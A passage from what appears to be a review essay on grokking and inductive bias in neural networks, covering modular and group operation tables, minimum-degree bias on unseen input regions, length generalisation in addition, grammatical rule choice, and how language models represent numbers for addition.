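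A second change produced a milder version of the same contrast. When Yildirim fixed the attention so that a, b and the equals sign always had equal weight, an ordinary transformer learned addition without a delay in all ten runs. On S₅, it reached about 99% accuracy, but no sooner than before. The network must still have been somewhat sensitive to the order of its inputs, although Yildirim describes fixed attention as making it insensitive to order. Only 840 of the 14,400 cells for S₅ give the same answer in either order, so a network unaffected by order could get at most 53% of the table right.

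Weight decay has better support as a general bias, since Power and colleagues measured its large effect on S₅, which is not cyclic. Jeong and colleagues' method also extends well beyond cyclic groups. Confining the network brought generalisation forward on all twelve groups they tested. On addition modulo 97, the median number of steps to generalise fell from 8,304 to 104. On two groups, ordinary networks never generalised in the time allowed, while confined ones needed a few hundred steps.

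However, only the method for calculating the subspace is general there. The subspace differs from group to group, and the experimenter needs the full table to calculate it. Huh's model is a compromise between the two, because its built-in matrix products favour groups without the experimenter specifying which one.

### Does faster grokking mean a better bias?

A network that generalises sooner does not necessarily have a stronger preference for the rule. In Yildirim's experiments, the ordinary transformer filled in the whole addition table at two learning rates, one six times the other. It took 54,160 passes at the lower rate and 7,800 at the higher one, with no change to the architecture.

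Networks with GELU and ReLU activations also seem to reach similar solutions at different speeds. In single runs with the same weight decay, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* found a delay of 54,000 steps with GELU and 180,000 with ReLU. The typical size of the weights at generalisation was nearly the same, at 0.0236 and 0.0219 respectively. In another comparison, the five strongest frequencies accounted for about 75% of the embeddings' variation with either function.

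The delay is an even less reliable guide, because it depends on when the network fits the training data as well as when it generalises. When Jeong and colleagues trained on small batches of cells, their network fitted the training cells at step 15,200 and generalised at step 19,300. The delay almost vanished, partly because fitting took longer. The networks that Mohamadi and colleagues started with very small weights had no delay but still generalised later than the others.

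A more direct measure of a bias is the smallest share of the table from which a network finds the right completion. Power and colleagues measured this for different operations and training methods. But the 2026 studies of architecture each report their main comparisons at a single share, either 20% or 30%, so they show which designs are faster at that share but not which need fewer cells. The smallest share also depends on how long the network is trained. If training time rises by 40 to 50% for each percentage point of the S₅ table removed, doubling the number of steps lowers the smallest share by about two points.

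The experiments of Doshi and colleagues largely avoid this problem because the networks end up with different answers to the same cells. Without weight decay, the network has almost no training errors left once it has fitted the corrupted cells, so there is little reason for further training to change its answers. With strong weight decay, it stops giving the corrupted answers and returns the true sums. For addition, at least, weight decay affects which table the network ends up learning as well as how quickly it learns it.

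## Unseen regions, longer inputs and natural data

Most of the experiments described so far held out a random part of a finite table, so the training cells still covered nearly every row and column. In other settings, the held-out cases often share a property that no training case has, such as lying in a particular region of the domain or being longer than any training input.

### When a whole region is missing

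Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied functions whose inputs are strings of 1s and −1s. Suppose the target is x₁x₂, the product of the first two numbers, and x₁ is 1 in every training string. The simpler function x₂ then fits just as well, and so does every function of the form

x₁x₂ + (1 − x₁)Δ(x)

because 1 − x₁ is always 0 in training. More strings from the same region cannot help. In the unseen region x₁ is −1, so the target equals −x₂, and a learner that has settled on x₂ gets every unseen string wrong.

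Any function on these strings can be written in exactly one way as a sum of products of inputs, each with a coefficient. The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it. Among the functions that fit the training strings, the minimum-degree solution has the smallest sum of squared coefficients on the highest-degree products, with ties settled by the next degree down, and so on. This solution is always unique, and in the example above it is x₂.

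The minimum-degree solution can be hard to guess. Suppose three voters each vote 1 or −1 and the target is the majority, which is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2. If voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in training, the minimum-degree solution is

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2

This polynomial has degree two instead of three and is right for every combination in training. When voters 1 and 2 vote −1 and voter 3 votes 1, it gives 1, although the majority vote is −1.

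Abbe and colleagues prove that a random-features model reaches the minimum-degree solution when the target depends on only a few of very many inputs. This model is a network with one hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained and the first layer keeps its random starting weights. Gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest output weights. With d inputs, each hidden unit contains very little of any particular product of k inputs, so representing that product requires squared output weights of order dᵏ. Low-degree products therefore need the smallest weights. The bias towards small weights, which helps networks find modular addition, leads to the wrong function here.

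In experiments with 15 inputs, the researchers trained on every string outside the withheld region and repeated each run ten times. A transformer whose attention covers the whole string came very close to the minimum-degree solution on all three targets. A network with four hidden layers and a wide two-layer network showed a weaker bias toward that solution and learned mixtures that kept part of the higher-degree function.

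Abbe and colleagues also found exceptions. They trained transformers in which each position could attend only to earlier ones, and which had no position embeddings (lists of numbers that mark where a token stands). The target was the product of two of 16 inputs, with one of the two frozen at 1. In six of eight placements, these transformers learned mostly or entirely the simpler function. But when the relevant inputs were the first two and the first was frozen, the average result was

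0.45x₁ + 0.55x₀x₁

where x₀ is the first input. In the unseen region this equals −0.1x₁, which has the right sign but a tenth of the right size. A similar mixture appeared when the last two inputs mattered and the last was frozen. With position embeddings, the share of the true product never exceeded 0.17 in any placement.

The number of irrelevant inputs also affects which function the model learns. When the target was the product of four inputs and there were no others, the ordinary transformer almost recovered it, even though one input was frozen during training. After the researchers added a few irrelevant inputs, it learned the product of only the three relevant inputs that weren't frozen. Both functions fit the training strings equally well in each case, so inductive bias explains the near-success as much as the failure.

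### Inputs with more than two values

Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, tested whether the same bias appears when inputs can take more than two values. In one experiment, 15 inputs could each be −1, 0 or 1, and the target was again x₁x₂. At least one of x₁ and x₂ was always 1 in training, so the training data left out the four combinations in which each was −1 or 0.

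The minimum-degree solution is x₁ + x₂ − 1. A transformer instead learned something very close to

½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²)

which has degree four. The three functions agree on the five training cells and differ on the other four.

| x₁, x₂ | True product | Minimum-degree solution | Function learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **−1, −1** | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| **−1, 0** | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| **0, −1** | 0 | −2 | −1 |
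| **0, 0** | 0 | −1 | 0 |

On these values, the complicated-looking polynomial equals the smaller of the two inputs. The network may therefore still have favoured a simple rule, but one that is simple by a measure other than polynomial degree. The result also depended on the learning rate. At a rate ten times lower, which had produced the minimum-degree solution for inputs of ±1, the network had not converged to any function after six million steps.

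Random-features models can also depart from the minimum degree on such inputs. However, Pushkin and colleagues prove that the bias returns if the values are evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane. Multiplying two such points adds their angles, so the target x₁x₂ becomes modular addition. Networks that learn the addition table also arrange the numbers this way. But even with these inputs, a random-features model trained only on the row and column for 0 will approach x₁ + x₂ − 1 rather than x₁x₂, and the result is usually not on the circle.

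### Longer inputs

Ordinary addition is defined for numbers of any length, whereas an operation table is finite. Every training set has a longest number, and a network that has learned to add should also handle longer ones.

Abbe and colleagues studied a version of this problem in which the target is the product of all the inputs and the training strings contain at most r entries of −1. With 15 inputs and r = 10, the minimum-degree solution has 30,827 terms, one for every product of up to ten inputs, while the target has only one term. This solution is correct on all the training strings, but by their theorem its mean squared error over all strings is above one million. Answering 0 every time would give an error of 1. When they trained a network with different values of r, it learned less of the full product when r was lower.

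Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, describe a sum of two n-digit numbers as a list of n pairs of digits. For example, 347 + 285 becomes (7, 5), (4, 8), (3, 2). Training on three-digit numbers covers only lists of three pairs, and longer numbers add dimensions that never varied in training. The paper proves a version of the no-free-lunch theorem for this setting, in which all ways of extrapolating to longer inputs do equally well when averaged over every function that agrees with the short examples.

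Three-digit sums contain no information about what a fourth digit contributes. A learner that ignores every input digit beyond the third from the right fits them perfectly and then gives 4,218 + 1,305 = 523. To get 5,523, it has to assume that every column works the same way.

Some models handle long numbers after training on only a few. Chen and colleagues argue that this is consistent with the theorem, because having a few long examples is very different from having none. Even a few five-digit sums rule out the function that ignores the later digits.

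#### Building in the repetition

Position embeddings are one way to build into a transformer the assumption that columns work alike. Chen and colleagues analysed a much simplified form of attention that depends only on position. With absolute embeddings, each position has its own adjustable numbers. Training never adjusts the numbers for positions beyond the training length, and the model learns to give them no influence. With relative embeddings, a weight depends on the distance between two positions, so what the model learns about neighbouring digits in short numbers also applies in long ones. The simplified model then generalises to longer inputs exactly when the target needs only distances that were present in training.

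The way a sum is written can hinder generalisation. With the digits reversed and no padding, 1 + 1234 is a shorter string than 123 + 123, although it involves a longer number. The distance between digits with the same place value also varies. Chen and colleagues therefore designed an embedding that compares each digit's distance from markers such as the plus and equals signs.

Researchers trained transformers on four-digit addition, using either an ordinary relative embedding or a new one, and tested them on five-digit addition. After 20,000 steps, the ordinary embedding failed on the longer sums and the new one succeeded. After 200,000 steps, the new one was almost perfect. On a string-copying task, trained on lengths of one to five, only the new embedding worked for lengths of six to ten. These are modest extensions, and the success came from an assumption that the researchers built in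 because they already knew how column addition works.

"Longer" arithmetic can mean adding larger numbers or adding more of them. In *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization*, Ito, Campbell and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers use the term length generalisation for both. They represent a calculation as a circuit of additions and multiplications. Adding two larger numbers changes only the circuit's inputs, whereas adding more numbers makes the circuit larger and deeper.

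Both problems become finite if a learner can work in steps. A network that has the whole addition table modulo 97 can add a list of any length, two numbers at a time, using only entries it already has. Column addition needs a table of only 200 entries, for two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. The difficulty is then applying the same table repeatedly. Chen and colleagues give a related explanation of why language models do better when they write out intermediate steps. Each written digit of the answer becomes part of the input for the next step, which makes the function at each step easier to learn.

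#### Plus and quus again

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's puzzle to language models. They measured how often models gave exactly the right answer to additions of increasing length. All the models were close to perfect at the lengths used in training, but their accuracy collapsed beyond those lengths. They also examined six remedies from earlier work. Many extended the range, some a good deal, but none removed the collapse.

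Barman and colleagues argue that a model that had learned the rule should fail gradually, as errors of memory and precision build up. A sudden collapse is closer to what we would expect from a model that had learned a quus-like function. The collapse is reasonable evidence that the models had not learned a procedure that works at every length, but it does not show which quus-like function they had learned. A model could also have a correct procedure for each column but be unable to locate the columns in a longer string, as Chen and colleagues' results with different embeddings suggest.

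They conclude that good scores on held-out cases, even unusual ones, should not count as sufficient evidence that a model has a rule. They propose testing separately whether a model can form a general function and whether it can apply one. In one test, they used 214 school mathematics problems, each paired with a variant that had the same structure but a different story and different quantities. The model had to write the general function behind the first problem and apply it to the numbers in the second.

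The test is useful even though its 214 problems are also a finite set of cases, because a written formula specifies an answer for every input and a reader can check the formula without trying every input. The model may still not use the formula when it answers other questions.

### Sentences that fit two rules

A learner of English grammar faces a similar choice when turning "The dog can swim" into the question "Can the dog swim?" It could move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence or the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results for "The dog that can swim will bark". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?", while moving the first one gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

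In *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks on questions that fitted both a grammatical rule and a rule based on word order, then tested them on questions that separated the two. They did the same with a second task, changing a verb's tense, in which the verb could agree with either its subject or the nearest noun. Which rule a network favoured varied with details of its design, including the type of recurrent unit, a component that processes a sentence one word at a time. Only networks whose connections followed the sentence's grammatical tree consistently favoured the grammatical rule on both tasks.

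Murty and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found that ordinary transformers could come to favour the grammatical rule if training continued long after their accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence had stopped improving. Transformers of intermediate depth did better than very shallow or very deep ones. As with operation tables, testing a network soon after it has fitted its training data can give the wrong impression of which rule it will eventually follow.

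### Grokking on images, reviews and molecules

With natural data, the right answer for a new case often resembles the answers for similar cases. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) had to change the usual training conditions to produce grokking on such data.

| Data | Training examples | Starting weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Handwritten digits** | 1,000 instead of 60,000 | Larger than usual | Test accuracy rose long after fitting |
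| **Film reviews** | 1,000 | 6 times the usual size | Fitted within 100 steps, began to generalise around step 1,000 |
| **Molecules** | 200 | 3 times the usual size | Test loss fell sharply around step 10,000 |

With ordinary starting weights, none of the three showed the delay. Even with the changes, the improvement was less abrupt on film reviews than on operation tables.

Liu and colleagues explain the delay by the overall size of the weights. Networks with large weights can fit the training data in many ways, most of which generalise badly, while networks that generalise well tend to have weights of moderate size. A network that starts with large weights quickly finds a nearby fit, and weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights to a size at which the network generalises. If weight decay alone causes this shrinking, the time to generalise should be inversely proportional to its strength.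 Liu and colleagues found this relationship on modular addition and, over a narrower range, on handwritten digits.

Liu and colleagues argue that operation tables produce a delay from ordinary starting weights because performance on them depends far more on how the network represents its inputs than performance on handwritten digits does. With a poor representation, a network might be limited to 95% accuracy on the digits but can only guess on a table.

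They tested this by blending the original images with an ideal version in which every pixel of a 2 had the value 2, and so on for the other digits. With all 60,000 images, moving between the two versions made very little difference to the training or test loss, so the raw pixels were already almost as good as labels. In an addition task, blending orderly and random representations of the numbers changed the training loss little but the test loss a great deal.

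This is good evidence that interpolation suits handwritten digits. Digits are unusually easy, though, so the result for 60,000 images does not establish the same for natural data in general. Liu and colleagues created delays by using poor starting weights and too few examples, so those delays do not show that images contain a hidden rule like modular addition.

As of 2022, Liu and colleagues had not seen clear grokking in large language models. They suggested that the best representation of language may be much messier than that of a number table, and that a model already trained on large amounts of text does not have to learn its representations from scratch. The later result on grammatical rules shows that delayed generalisation can happen with sentences, at least in small transformers trained on a single task.

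Evidence from general training on text is less direct. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) examined a language model at successive points in its training. Early on, the model mainly learned patterns of language such as syntax and phrase structure. Later, a classifier applied to the model's internal activity could identify the correct digit of an answer with increasing success. Arithmetic therefore came after language, but this order does not establish grokking, which would require the model to have fitted its arithmetic examples long before it could solve new ones.

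### How language models add

Unlike networks trained on one operation table, language models learn arithmetic from general text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models on the complete addition table for integers from 0 to 99, which contains 10,000 sums. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. These figures are not held-out accuracies, because some of the sums may have appeared in the training text.

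The models represented a number a by a combination of a itself and the values

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The cosines and sines place the number a on four circles, and the linear term places it on a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a helix. In principle, these parts are enough for addition. For 37 + 85, the circle with period 100 gives the last two digits, 22, and the line shows that the total is over 100.

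Networks trained on addition modulo 97 use similar circles, but the frequencies vary between runs. The periods in language models suit the decimal system. People count with numbers, order them and write them in base ten, so numbers in ordinary text are not arbitrary symbols.

To test whether GPT-J used the helix, the researchers changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the model's internal representation of the new number with one for the original number. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the original answer. Inserting the model's full representation raised the score by up to 8.34. The helix, which needs only nine values, raised it by 7.21. The nine directions that captured most of the variation in the model's activity raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order did not have this effect.

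They also traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carries the two numbers' helices to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. About 1% of the feed-forward neurons were enough for the model to complete 80% of the sums.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock procedure, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers' angles. That step distinguishes the clock procedure from the pizza procedure, so their evidence for the circles and the answer's helix is stronger than their evidence for the clock procedure itself. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. On some other tasks, including division by 5 without a remainder, the helix explained less than the model's nine main directions did, so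 the representation of numbers probably has further structure.

A competing account holds that language models have no single procedure for arithmetic. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes earlier work that attributes arithmetic to a collection of neurons, each applying a rule of thumb. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied the same three models as that work. The two accounts may be partly compatible. A neuron that responds whenever the total ends in 2 applies a rule of thumb, but its response is also a periodic function of the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark also allow that the clock may be one of several methods a model combines.

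For word problems, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* cites evidence that models represent the operation abstractly before calculating. A model could therefore recognise an unfamiliar story as an addition problem and still get the sum wrong because the numbers are too long.

### Do natural data remove the choice?

One position is that choosing between completions is a problem mainly in artificial tasks. Abbe and colleagues note that almost any combination of symbols can be a valid input in arithmetic, which is much less true of text. Natural inputs may also lie in a small, well-sampled part of the space of possible inputs, where a new input is usually close to informative training samples. The digit images in *Omnigrok* fit this description. On this view, researchers can expect interpolation to work for photographs and should not draw conclusions about them from modular addition.

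Ebtekar and colleagues object that a general-purpose model cannot rely on an assumption suited to one kind of data. They point to image recognition, where convolutional networks replaced hand-designed features and then largely gave way to networks with even less built-in structure. The more general a model is, the harder it is to say in advance which cases should count as similar. Training must still favour some of the functions that fit the data over others, and Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that this comes from a broad preference for functions that short programs can compute.

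Their evidence comes from other researchers' work, and they call it preliminary. One result concerns wide networks with random weights. Disproportionately many of their weight settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute, so picking weights at random until they fit the training data would tend to produce a function that a small network can represent. Small networks can encode small logical circuits, which connects this tendency to short programs. A second result relates a measure of weight size in one family of networks to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function.

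Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge gaps in both arguments. A narrow network is not the same as a short program, and nobody has shown that the preference extends to all short programs. Practical training does not pick weights at random, and it is unclear whether training minimises the measure of weight size used in the second result.

They also cite work on learning within a text sequence, where a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its input without any change to its weights. Some researchers have argued that this resembles Bayesian inference or even Solomonoff induction. Others have trained networks on the output of random programs so that they approximate Solomonoff induction directly. Ebtekar and colleagues caution that the synthetic data can't fully explain the results, because a network that fits such data could still produce any output on new inputs, so some of the bias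 must have been present before training.

The experiments on withheld regions count against a simple version of this proposal. For the product of 15 inputs, a strict minimum-degree learner would learn a function with 30,827 terms instead of a single product that takes one line of code. Real networks showed this bias only partly, but they showed it more as the training strings became more restricted. Abbe and colleagues suggest that a bias towards symmetry, reusable parts or short descriptions would often suit reasoning tasks better. This suggests that researchers still need to build in such a bias, at least for the networks and tasks studied.

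Unlike those networks, large language models start a task with information from their pretraining text. That text can be part of the information that makes a function accessible, in Ebtekar and colleagues' sense. A model trained on text about Latin squares and modular arithmetic can use both on the letter puzzle with ten blanks, while a network that starts with random weights has only the fifteen printed cells and its inductive bias.
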